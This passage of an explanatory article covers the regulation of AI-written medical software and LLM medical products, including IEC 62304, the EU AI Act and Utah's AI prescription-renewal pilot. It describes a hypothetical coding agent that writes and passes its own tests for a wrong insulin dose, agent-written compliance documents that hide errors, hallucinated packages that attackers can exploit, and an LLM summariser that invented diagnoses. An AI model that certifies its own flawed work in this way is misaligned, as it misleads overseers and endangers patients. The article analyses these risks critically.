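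Saving the prompts is useful, but someone still has to turn them into a current list of what the software must do. The prompt log lists the doctor's requests in the order they were made, including ideas the doctor later abandoned. The standard also requires the maker to approve, record and test changes, which is difficult if an agent rewrites half the program to make a small change, such as enlarging a button.

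### Whether generated code is the maker's own

IEC 62304 has special rules for "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, and older software without adequate records of its development. The device maker must identify each piece by name, supplier and version. For classes B and C, the maker must also state what the piece must do and review the supplier's published list of known faults.

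Code that an agent writes for a particular device doesn't fit the first part of this definition, because it is made for that device and isn't generally available. No supplier publishes a list of its faults, either. The better reading is that generated code is the maker's own and needs the same design and testing as code from an employee.

The second part of the definition can mislead doctors who build first and think about regulation later. Their existing code has no development records, so it looks a lot like SOUP, but the standard does not let a maker treat an entire medical device software system as SOUP. The doctor would have to write the requirements and design afterwards, test the code against them and fix whatever failed, which might well take longer than starting again.

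Much of what an agent puts into a program is SOUP. Agents routinely install packages, ready-made code from public collections, to handle tasks such as logins or dates. Each package goes on the maker's list of SOUP. Some of the packages that agents name may not exist. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of code. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended were invented, compared with 21.7% for open models. An attacker can publish harmful code under an invented name and wait for an agent to install it. Checking the list would catch many such cases, but the doctor would have to know that it exists.

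The LLM inside a chatbot is also SOUP under this definition, since its supplier built it for general use. The maker can easily record the model's name and version. A list of known faults is harder to get, because suppliers publish test scores and general warnings but cannot list every question the model will answer wrongly.

### Whether the coding tool needs validation

IEC 62304 does not require makers to validate the tools that write their code, that is, to show with records that the tools reliably do their intended job. For class C software, makers must plan which tools and methods they will use. For classes B and C, they must control any tool or setting that could affect the product, which would include the coding agent's version and standing instructions.

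ISO 13485, the international standard for quality systems at device makers, is stricter. It requires a company to validate software used in its quality system before first use and, where appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk. An accompanying technical report includes a compiler, which turns source code into a form a computer can run, among its examples. If a company should consider validating a compiler, it is hard to argue that it can ignore a coding agent.

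However, testing an agent in the same way would prove little. A compiler normally produces the same output from the same source code, so tests are a good guide to its later results. A coding agent may respond differently to the same request, and its supplier may replace the model every few months. It is more practical to check everything the agent produces, because if the checks on the code are good enough, the reliability of the tool that wrote it matters much less.

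That argument fails when the agent also does the checking. Suppose the Ohio clinic's agent writes the calculator and its tests, runs them and records that they passed. If the agent forgot to account for active insulin, it may write a test that expects the wrong dose of 8, and then record a pass. A company that relies on an agent to check code should validate it for that job, for example by planting known mistakes in the code and counting how many the agent finds. A doctor can get much of the same protection by writing down twenty patient cases and their correct doses before the agent starts.

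### The FDA's quality system rule

The FDA now uses the same standard. Its Quality Management System Regulation, in effect since 2 February 2026, replaced most of the agency's own 1996 requirements with ISO 13485. The old rule already required companies to validate software they used in production or in the quality system, so the change created no new duty for coding tools. A company selling in both markets can now run one quality system and submit much the same evidence about its coding agent in each.

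The FDA had also finalised guidance in September 2025 on how to check production and quality system software. It recommends testing functions most rigorously when their failure could endanger patients, and allows lighter, less scripted testing for the rest. By that logic, an agent that approves test results for an insulin app needs far more checking than one that corrects spelling in a manual.

The two regimes differ more for home-made software. UpDoc has to follow the FDA's rule because it sells a class II device, but the Ohio clinic does not, as long as only its own patients use the calculator. A practice in Norway that relied on Article 5(5) for the same calculator would need a quality system, a public declaration and evidence that its code met the safety requirements, none of which US device law requires of the Ohio clinic.

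### Defects in AI-written code

These duties matter more because mistakes by coding agents aren't rare. Veracode, a company that sells code-security testing, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. The models introduced a known type of security flaw in 45% of cases, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Veracode chose tasks in which an insecure solution was possible, so the figure doesn't mean 45% of all AI-written code is unsafe.

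Songwen Zhao and colleagues used a more realistic test in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025). They took 200 requests for new features from real open-source projects, deliberately choosing difficult ones that had once led human programmers to introduce a vulnerability. One agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 61% of the requests, but only 10.5% of its solutions were also secure. A doctor who can't read code has no way to tell whether working code is secure. The missing row-level security in Brunner's practice was this kind of hidden fault.

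Passing tests is also weaker evidence than it appears. In 2026 the AI evaluation group METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed their projects' automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*).

The agents in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are considerably better. None of the studies involved medical software, so they can't show how often an agent would get an insulin dose wrong. But they support the standard's assumption that a maker should plan for failure even when a program seems to work.

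### Compliance documents written by an LLM

A doctor who has an agent write the software will be tempted to have it write the paperwork too. An LLM can produce a requirements list, a risk analysis and a traceability table in minutes, and a small practice may have no other affordable way to get them. It can also be good at finding gaps, such as a requirement with no test or a package missing from the SOUP list.

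The danger is greatest when the agent writes the documents from the finished code. If the calculator never subtracts active insulin, an accurate description of the code will leave out the requirement to do so. The risk analysis may omit the hazard, the tests will check for a result of 8, and every row of the traceability table will be complete. An auditor who checks the documents against each other would find no contradictions. To find the error, someone has to ask what happens to a patient who injected insulin two hours ago. The doctor is better qualified to ask that than most programmers, but has to write down the answer before the agent writes the code.

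## Language-model products on the European market

A company that sells a medical LLM product in the EU can't use the in-house exemption that a practice like Nassehi's might try. If the product is in class IIa or higher, a notified body must assess it. Prof. Valmed, a German tool that answers doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment, went through that assessment. Annie, which summarises incoming letters for general practices in Britain, did not have to, because it is registered there in the lowest risk class. In 2025 a London patient found that Annie had produced a record of diabetes and suspected heart disease, neither of which the patient had.

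### Prof. Valmed's class IIb certificate

A notified body certified Prof. Valmed as a class IIb device in spring 2025, according to *Medical co-pilot* (2025), a press release from VDE, the German technology association that guided the company through certification. VDE does not name the body. The company's instructions for use give the same class, and selling a device under a false CE mark is illegal, so there is little reason to doubt the certificate.

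A doctor types a question, and the software searches a database of more than 2.5 million guidelines, studies and other medical documents. It passes the relevant passages to an LLM, which writes an answer with references. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

iatroX's *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, a post by a British competitor, describes the intended use. The tool gives physicians and medical staff recommendations for diagnosing, treating or monitoring disease. Users must have medical training and must not base a decision on the tool alone. The company also warns that the answers draw on a limited set of guidelines and that recommendations vary between countries.

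It is less clear whether the tool may advise on a particular patient. In March 2026, according to iatroX, the company's terms of use still ruled out patient-specific recommendations. But medatixx (2025), which makes software for German medical practices, had already announced an interface that would let tools like Prof. Valmed use years of patient records for personalised recommendations. T-Systems' *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment* (2026) describes a product that takes account of a patient's age, gender and medical history. The notified body may have approved a wider purpose in the meantime, but none of these public documents mentions that. A certificate covers only the purpose that the notified body assessed, so a practice that wants to connect its records should ask whether that purpose includes patient-specific recommendations.

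A notified body mostly reviews the maker's own evidence, including the risk analysis, software tests and clinical evaluation, and doesn't usually run its own benchmark. In this case, the AI Quality & Testing Hub, which VDE founded with the state of Hesse, both developed and tested the software. *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* (Kirschner, Epping and colleagues, 2026) reports that the methods and results of the tests behind the certificate are not public. A hospital therefore knows that a notified body found the evidence sufficient, but not how many wrong answers that body was willing to accept.

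Kirschner and colleagues ran their own test in June 2025, with 130 questions based on American neurology guidelines. Prof. Valmed answered 99 correctly (76.2%), 19 inaccurately and nine wrongly. It refused the other three, which were about diagnosing brain death. It did significantly better than eight of the 16 other LLM set-ups tested, most of which couldn't look anything up. It did significantly worse than one, a reasoning model that searched only two neurology websites. The questions were already public, so they might have been in any of these models' training data.

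Prof. Valmed did less well in a rheumatology test. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) compared the three tools on 60 written cases of rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that resemble them. Prof. Valmed's first suggestion was the correct diagnosis in 23.3% of cases, compared with 26.7% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 35.0% for OpenEvidence. With so few cases, the difference between any two tools was not statistically significant. Prof. Valmed also frequently cited sources that appeared unrelated to the question, often drug information sheets, which is a serious weakness because companies promote it mainly for its traceable sources.

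Neither study measured whether doctors make better diagnoses with the tool. A randomised trial listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, is designed to test this with 82 physicians, but it had not begun enrolling in early 2026.

### Annie and the patient who did not have diabetes

Annie, made by the British company Anima Health, reads documents sent to a general practice and suggests a summary and codes, the standard labels that let other software find every patient with a given diagnosis. The main account of its failure is a Fortune report, *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), for which the magazine reviewed the affected patient's records.

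The patient, a healthy person in their mid-20s, had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around the same time, a summary labelled "generated by Annie AI" appeared in the patient's record. It left out the tonsillitis and described chest pain and shortness of breath, likely due to angina. It also listed type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses. The document had supposedly come from "Health Hospital" at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

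The patient was then invited to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes, presumably because of the false entry. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse asked about the diagnosis. They looked through the record together and found the AI summaries.

The address looks like placeholder text. Annie may have received no readable letter and produced something like an example document instead, but this is a guess. Anima did not respond to Fortune's questions. The only official reply came from Matthew Noble, a National Health Service (NHS) representative, who called the incident a "one-off case of human error".

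According to Noble, a medical summariser (a member of staff who condenses documents for the record) noticed that Annie's version was wrong and started correcting it, but was then distracted and saved the original instead of the corrected version. The false diagnoses got into the record even though the reviewer had noticed the error, whereas the usual worry about human review is that people trust the software too much to notice its mistakes.

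Noble also said that AI never processes documents and that Anima only suggests codes and a summary to a human, but software can't summarise a letter without processing it. An NHS employee told Fortune that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" if the AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. This explanation is better, because people who file documents all day will sometimes click the wrong button, and the consequences depend on how bad the draft is. Anima could reduce the risk by preventing users from saving the AI's draft once someone has started to edit it.

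### Self-declaration and outside assessment

Annie's registration shows very little about how well it works. The EU MDR doesn't apply in Great Britain, which still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002. These derive from older EU directives, have no equivalent of Rule 11, and leave a lot of medical software in class I. The maker of a class I product declares that the product complies and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which does not test the product first. At the time of Nolan's report, Anima was seeking registration in class IIa, which requires an outside assessment.

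In the EU, Annie would probably have needed assessment by a notified body from the start, because doctors use its summaries and codes to make decisions about patients. Great Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark until 30 June 2030, according to iatroX, and in February 2026 the MHRA consulted on accepting them indefinitely. A British practice may therefore choose between a product that a notified body has assessed and one that only its maker has checked.

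| Problem | If the maker checks itself | If a notified body checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested for invented diagnoses | The maker finds out only if it looks | The assessor should ask for the tests |
| Staff can save the wrong draft | The same | The assessor should ask how real users handled the software |
| One summary in 10,000 is badly wrong | Complaints may reveal it | The assessor would probably miss it before launch, but later audits cover complaints |
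| A rival product is more accurate | No one has to check | The assessor may ask about alternatives, but the product need not be the best |

The two cases don't prove that certified products are safer, because Prof. Valmed and Annie do different jobs and nobody has published an error rate for Annie. Prof. Valmed also passed an outside assessment, yet in tests it answered about as well as uncertified tools. Still, an assessor might well have asked what happens when Annie's draft is wrong and the reviewer is busy.

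### When a note-taker becomes a medical device

AI note-takers raise the same question as Annie, because they also turn someone else's words into a medical record. Device law covers what the software writes after the recording, while the American lawsuits over note-takers are about consent to being recorded.

Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London and a part-time general practitioner, told Fortune that the main issue is that the software manipulates the original text. In his view, software that summarises is no longer passively recording and so acquires a medical device purpose. NHS England similarly advised in April 2025 that software that simply transcribes is unlikely to be a medical device, but software that summarises with generative AI is likely to be one. Two months later, it warned doctors that unapproved note-taking software could put patients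 at risk and breach data protection rules.

Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "It gets tight here on the stairs, and then it goes." A note-taker could record this in several ways:

| What the software writes | Likely status |
|---|---|
| The patient's exact words | Not a device |
| "Chest tightness on stairs, relieved by rest" | Probably a device in Britain, arguable in the EU |
| "Probable angina" | A device in both |
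| A suggested diagnosis code for angina | Probably a device in both, if it informs care |

In the second version, the software added a detail about rest that the patient never mentioned. Tightness that goes away with rest is typical of angina, so the addition makes that diagnosis seem more likely. The doctor may not notice it because the sentence reads like something a doctor would write.

In the EU, a company can argue that its software only saves typing, as the maker of Sokrates could. That is plausible if a note-taker just arranges what people said under headings. But if the company intends the output to inform diagnosis or treatment, the product must be at least class IIa. Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* announces that a notified body has certified its coding tool. The company believes the tool is only the second LLM-based product to reach class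 II. The certificate covers the coding assistant and may not cover the company's other products.

British products are mostly a class lower. Delaney said in 2025 that most note-takers in common use were in class I, and that at least one company, and probably many, was rushing to start on class IIa because it should already have had it. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that 27 note-takers are in use in the English health service. It describes a warning from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, which found errors in drug names and diagnoses, often noticed by the patients themselves. One patient was told they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage, after the software dropped "null" from the result "null demyelination".

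Software that only transcribes could make that mistake too. Whether a product transcribes or summarises is a sensible guide to its maker's purpose, but it doesn't show whether the product is safe.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts further duties on makers of "high-risk" AI systems. Under the test for products, as the law firm Taylor Wessing describes it, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that a listed EU law covers and requires to have an outside assessment. The EU MDR is one of the listed laws, so Prof. Valmed is high-risk because it needs a notified body. A device that its maker can certify alone generally is not high-risk. A company that can justify class I for its note-taker therefore avoids both the notified body and most of the AI Act.

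Several of the duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, resemble those in device law. Under the duties more specific to AI, the maker must check its training and test data for suitability and bias, and the system must log events automatically. The maker must also design the product so that people can supervise it effectively, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign that supervision to people with the right training and authority. The notified body checks compliance with the AI requirements as part of its ordinary device assessment, so the maker doesn't need a second certificate.

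These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it is now in force. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Lawmakers delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that makers need in order to comply were not ready.

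The amendment also narrows the definition of "safety component" to AI meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A help menu that uses an LLM to explain an infusion pump's buttons would probably fall outside this definition. The change makes little difference to Prof. Valmed, because the product is itself the medical device.

A maker that has lawfully sold a type of high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This exemption works reasonably well for a scanner, but it gives makers of LLM products a reason to keep an old model, because a new one could count as a significant change and bring in all the duties at once. Kirschner and colleagues already worry that certified products will fall behind because updates may need reassessment. When they wrote,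 public information suggested that Prof. Valmed ran on a design based on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

### Whether device law should take over

The device makers' trade associations MedTech Europe and Germany's BVMed wanted more than a delay. They asked lawmakers to apply the AI requirements only through device law. Parliament had similarly proposed moving all the listed product laws from section A of the list, where the AI Act's detailed duties apply directly, to section B, where they apply only through each product's own law. The final amendment moved only the machinery law.

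According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's December 2025 proposal to simplify the EU MDR would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. Notified bodies would review AI as part of the ordinary device assessment.

MedTech Europe argues that makers face double regulation. They already have to analyse risks, document their software and monitor it after sale. Proving the same things under two laws costs money without obviously protecting anyone. The burden is heaviest for small companies, which developed many of these products.

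Critics of the plan answer that the two laws don't have the same requirements. The EU MDR focuses mainly on safety and performance and has no detailed rules on biased training data or on how people should supervise AI. If the Commission moves medical devices to section B before it has written equivalent rules into device law, patients could lose those protections for years.

The critics have the stronger argument on timing, because the 2026 amendment already offers a more careful way to cut duplication. It lets the Commission lift an AI Act duty where device law gives equivalent protection, but only after identifying the overlap. MedTech Europe can fairly reply that makers must follow both laws until the Commission acts, and nobody knows when it will. If Parliament and the national governments agree on the device reform before August 2028, most of the high-risk duties may never apply directly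 to medical devices.

### Who pays when the software causes harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, sets out who must compensate people injured by a defective product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state must write it into national law, but it does not bind Britain.

As under the old directive of 1985, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, while the old text left room for argument about whether software was a product. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect a doctor who only posts a chatbot's code online.

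Several other changes matter for LLM products:

- **Updates:** the maker can be liable for a defect that appears after sale if it comes from an update, or from the lack of a safety update, within the maker's control.
- **Components:** the company that supplied a defective LLM can be liable alongside the company that built the medical product on it.
- **Evidence:** if the injured person has a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant documents. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
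- **Complexity:** a court can also presume a defect or its link to the injury if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

If a practice in Lyon used a tool like Annie, a doctor might rely on a false diabetes entry and prescribe a drug that lowers glucose. A healthy patient who took it could faint and break a hip. The patient could not show why the LLM invented the diagnosis, but might not have to under the new rules. The court would also presume a defect if the maker had broken a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Wrongly putting the product in class I and skipping the notified body could count against the maker.

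A company in that position would probably blame the member of staff who saved the wrong version. Under the directive, someone else's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient, even if it contributed to the injury, although the maker may be able to recover part of the money from the practice. The patient would get no compensation for an unnecessary invitation to eye screening unless it caused an injury, which can include medically recognised psychological harm.

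## Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions

UpDoc adjusts insulin doses within limits a clinician has set, while an AI system in Utah decides whether a patient should keep getting a drug at all. On 6 January 2026, Utah and Doctronic, a New York company, announced an agreement that lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions for common long-term drugs. Doctronic already ran a free health chatbot and sold video appointments with doctors for $39.

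For at least the first seven months of Utah's pilot, a doctor approved each of the chatbot's prescription renewals before it reached a pharmacy. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes the chatbot as renewing prescriptions without a doctor, which the agreement allows only later.

### What Utah waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can waive particular state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, an arrangement often called a regulatory sandbox. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

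The parties signed in October 2025. The signed text, which still has the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), contains three main waivers:

- The state will not enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against the software, as long as the software only renews prescriptions.
- The software does not have to meet some duties of telehealth providers, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to each patient.
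- The state will not discipline a doctor just for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, if that doctor has no direct contact with the patient.

The third waiver shows that the parties expected a doctor's name to stay on the prescription even after doctors stopped checking each one.

Utah did not waive any privacy law, any federal law or an injured patient's right to sue. The agreement is stricter than HIPAA in one respect, because it bars Doctronic from selling users' data or using it for advertising even after removing the identifiers. This restriction matters because HIPAA may not apply to Doctronic if, like a cash-only doctor, it never bills insurers electronically. The company promises to comply with HIPAA anyway.

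The agreement does not require insurance. Doctronic must protect the state from claims over the pilot, but that protection doesn't extend to a patient who wins a judgment the company can't pay. Doctronic's terms of service also stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state objected to both terms in May, four months after the launch.

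Doctronic has to send the state a monthly report on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed with it, and what users complained about. It must also report any known harm from a renewal. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 months, so the pilot needed an extension to continue past October 2026.

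### Which drugs the system may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs and supplements, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose.

The list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. A patient therefore can't use the system to renew insulin, but can renew glipizide, a diabetes pill that can also cause dangerously low blood sugar.

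The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin and five statins, and the same memo gives kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins. The list also includes levothyroxine, which doctors normally monitor with regular blood tests. The exclusion seems to cover only the drugs for which monitoring is most urgent.

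### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

Suppose a patient in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. The patient opens Doctronic's web app, which must first disclose that it uses generative AI, what happens to the patient's data, and how to complain to the state. The patient can ask for a human doctor at any point after that.

| Step | When the system continues | What it does otherwise |
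|---|---|---|
| The patient proves their identity through an outside service | The identity is confirmed | Refuses |
| The patient photographs the pill bottle | The name matches, and the drug and dose are readable | Refuses and gives an email address for support |
| The system checks Surescripts, a national network with records of dispensed drugs | No newer prescription has a different dose or schedule | Escalates to a Utah doctor |
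| It asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests | The answers fit clinical guidelines | Escalates to a doctor |
| It decides whether to renew | Renewal is appropriate, and in the first phase a doctor agrees | Escalates to a doctor |
| The pharmacist sees that an AI issued the renewal | The pharmacist has no concerns | The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor |

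The system refuses a request outright mainly when it can't confirm the patient or the prescription, or when the drug isn't on the list. It sends requests that raise medical doubts to a doctor.

The interview is the weakest step because the system has only the patient's answers and pharmacy dispensing records. Suppose a hospital took this patient off lisinopril last week because their kidneys were failing. Surescripts may still show an active prescription, and the patient may not remember which pill the hospital stopped. The system also can't check whether the drug is working. Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy magazine, quotes the objection that Doctronic, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril.

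### How much doctors check

The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards, when the patient may already have taken the drug. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a different account of the second phase, in which the company checks only 10% of cases. State officials described this phase in April much as the agreement does, so the agreement is probably more reliable unless the parties have changed it since.

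The agreement names the measures Doctronic must track in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores, so the state decides when the results are good enough. The state has been cautious so far, since the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. Either fewer than 250 patients had used it by then, or the state had continued full review longer than the agreement required.

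If none of the 250 patients in the first phase suffered a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. A second phase also without a serious injury would lower that limit to roughly 0.2%, so it matters whether doctors review all 1,000 patients' renewals or a tenth of them.

### The evidence before and after launch

Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a study of 500 urgent-care video appointments. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI better in 36.1% of them. Both of Doctronic's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, co-wrote the study.

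That study is weak support for this pilot, partly because the company took part in it. The study also looked at urgent care, which is mostly about working out what is wrong with someone today. It did not test whether the AI could find out what has changed since a doctor last saw the patient, which is what a renewal depends on.

The pilot's own first results, published in May, are more relevant. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites the 97% figure and calls the review "very reasonable".

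The lower figure is fairer, because the second doctor looked only at cases where the first had objected, so a second opinion could only improve the AI's score. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of these, and both doctors would question about 22. In the third phase all 22 would go to the pharmacy, and the monthly sample would probably include one or two of them.

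Most of those renewals may be harmless. State officials reported in April that no disagreement between the AI and a doctor had carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Doctors also disagree with each other, and they agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves, according to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board.

But the doctors worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about dizziness, the reviewing doctor would see a patient with no reported dizziness and might well approve the renewal. High agreement therefore shows that the AI draws reasonable conclusions from its own interviews, but it shows much less about whether the interviews are good. A better test would have a second clinician interview the same patients separately, with access to their medical records. The state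 has started an independent evaluation, which could include such a test.

The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors thought it was right to do so in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in the rest. Too much caution is the safer mistake in a new system. Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients an unnecessary wait, but it would also make the May figures a less reliable guide to the system's performance, since some of the additional approvals could be wrong.

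About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. An outside security test had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but officials thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

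### The medical board asks Utah to stop

In its proposal, Doctronic promised to share its results with the state medical board. But the board first heard of the agreement after the system was live, according to its letter of 20 April (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor looks for side effects and new interactions and checks that the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

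The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which points out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. Officials also reminded the board that its role is advisory, and suggested that the board had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

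The state's point about review was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later ones. In June, the American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, also distinguished between the phases. It acknowledged that doctors were reviewing renewals for now, but was concerned by any plan to let AI approve them without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

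The board did not get the suspension it argued for, but it probably influenced the changes that followed. In its May memo, the state proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and the rest of its class from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a recent blood test. The state also wanted Doctronic to delete its malpractice disclaimer and stop applying the damages cap to renewals. According to the later slides, one drug had come off the list and the terms of service had changed. The state and the board now have a joint working group.

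The memo mainly concerned whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's medical record before renewing a prescription. Officials considered requiring either the record or a free video appointment with a doctor. Instead, they required Doctronic only to recommend these options on the first or second visit, and to ask patients why if they decline.

The state argued that a strict rule would shut out people who have no regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. This is not very convincing, because someone without a doctor or a record could still have taken the free appointment. The strict rule would mainly have excluded people who refused both. Officials also concede in the memo that a patient's past records help most in long-term treatment, which is the pilot's whole purpose.

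### The case for easier renewals

According to Doctronic's proposal, 24 of Utah's 29 counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Renewals also take up a lot of doctors' time. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, writes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that doctors aren't paid for renewals patients request by email, and that many long-term prescriptions change little over time. Mello, whom the state lists as a member of its health AI advisory group, thinks the pilot deserves thoughtful analysis rather than outright dismissal.

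Supporters often cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their drugs as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, which would be about 37,500 deaths. But Pavelle's examples of friction include not being able to afford the drug, and renewing a prescription by AI doesn't lower the drug's price. Nobody has published an estimate of how many deaths faster renewals alone would prevent, and the number could be much smaller than 37,500.

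The state's best argument is that the pilot should be compared with ordinary care, not ideal care. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of 30 days' supply, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. If the AI asks every patient about side effects and a hurried doctor doesn't, the AI could be safer.

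The pharmacist rule also supports the other side. A patient who runs out of lisinopril on a Friday can often get enough from a pharmacist to last until a doctor is available, so the choice is not always between an AI renewal and going without. The pharmacist also sees the patient in person. The pilot could settle some of this disagreement if it compared Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renewed in the usual way, and measured hospital admissions as well as how often doctors agreed with the AI.

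### Medical practice or medical device

States license doctors and decide what counts as practising medicine. The FDA regulates the products doctors use but generally not their clinical judgement. This division is harder to apply when a product makes a decision that normally requires a medical licence.

Doctronic's proposal treats a renewal as medical practice, describing a routine refill as a lower-risk "patient encounter" that needs less regulatory scrutiny. According to TechBuzz News (2026), Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored the sandbox law, said the partnership reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device", with automation supporting human judgement. That describes the first phase well but not the third, in which most renewals would involve no human judgement until the pharmacist saw them.

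There is also a strong argument that the system is a device. Federal law covers software intended for treating disease, and Doctronic's software decides whether a patient's treatment should continue. The FDA reviewed UpDoc as a device even though a clinician sets its limits in advance. It would be odd to require clearance for software that changes a dose within a doctor's plan but not for software that renews a drug without a doctor.

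The system can be subject to both state rules on medical practice and FDA rules on medical devices. A surgical robot needs FDA authorisation even though only a licensed surgeon may operate it. Similarly, Utah can decide who may renew a prescription, and the FDA can still decide whether the software is safe enough to sell for that purpose.

The same code could become a regulated device when the pilot enters its second phase, without any action by the FDA. In the first phase, the AI gives a doctor a recommendation, and the doctor can review the reasons before approving it. This could fit the exclusion for clinical decision support, or at least the FDA's enforcement discretion. That argument no longer works in the later phases, because the recommendation goes to the pharmacy before any doctor sees it.

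The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That fits its recent approach to ChatGPT Health and wellness products. But the signal isn't a ruling that Doctronic's system falls outside the definition of a device, and a later commissioner could take a different view.

### Whether Utah's waiver is enough

States have always decided who may prescribe, but Utah's approval doesn't replace FDA clearance if the software needs it. Under the agreement, Doctronic remains subject to all federal law and must obtain any federal permission it needs.

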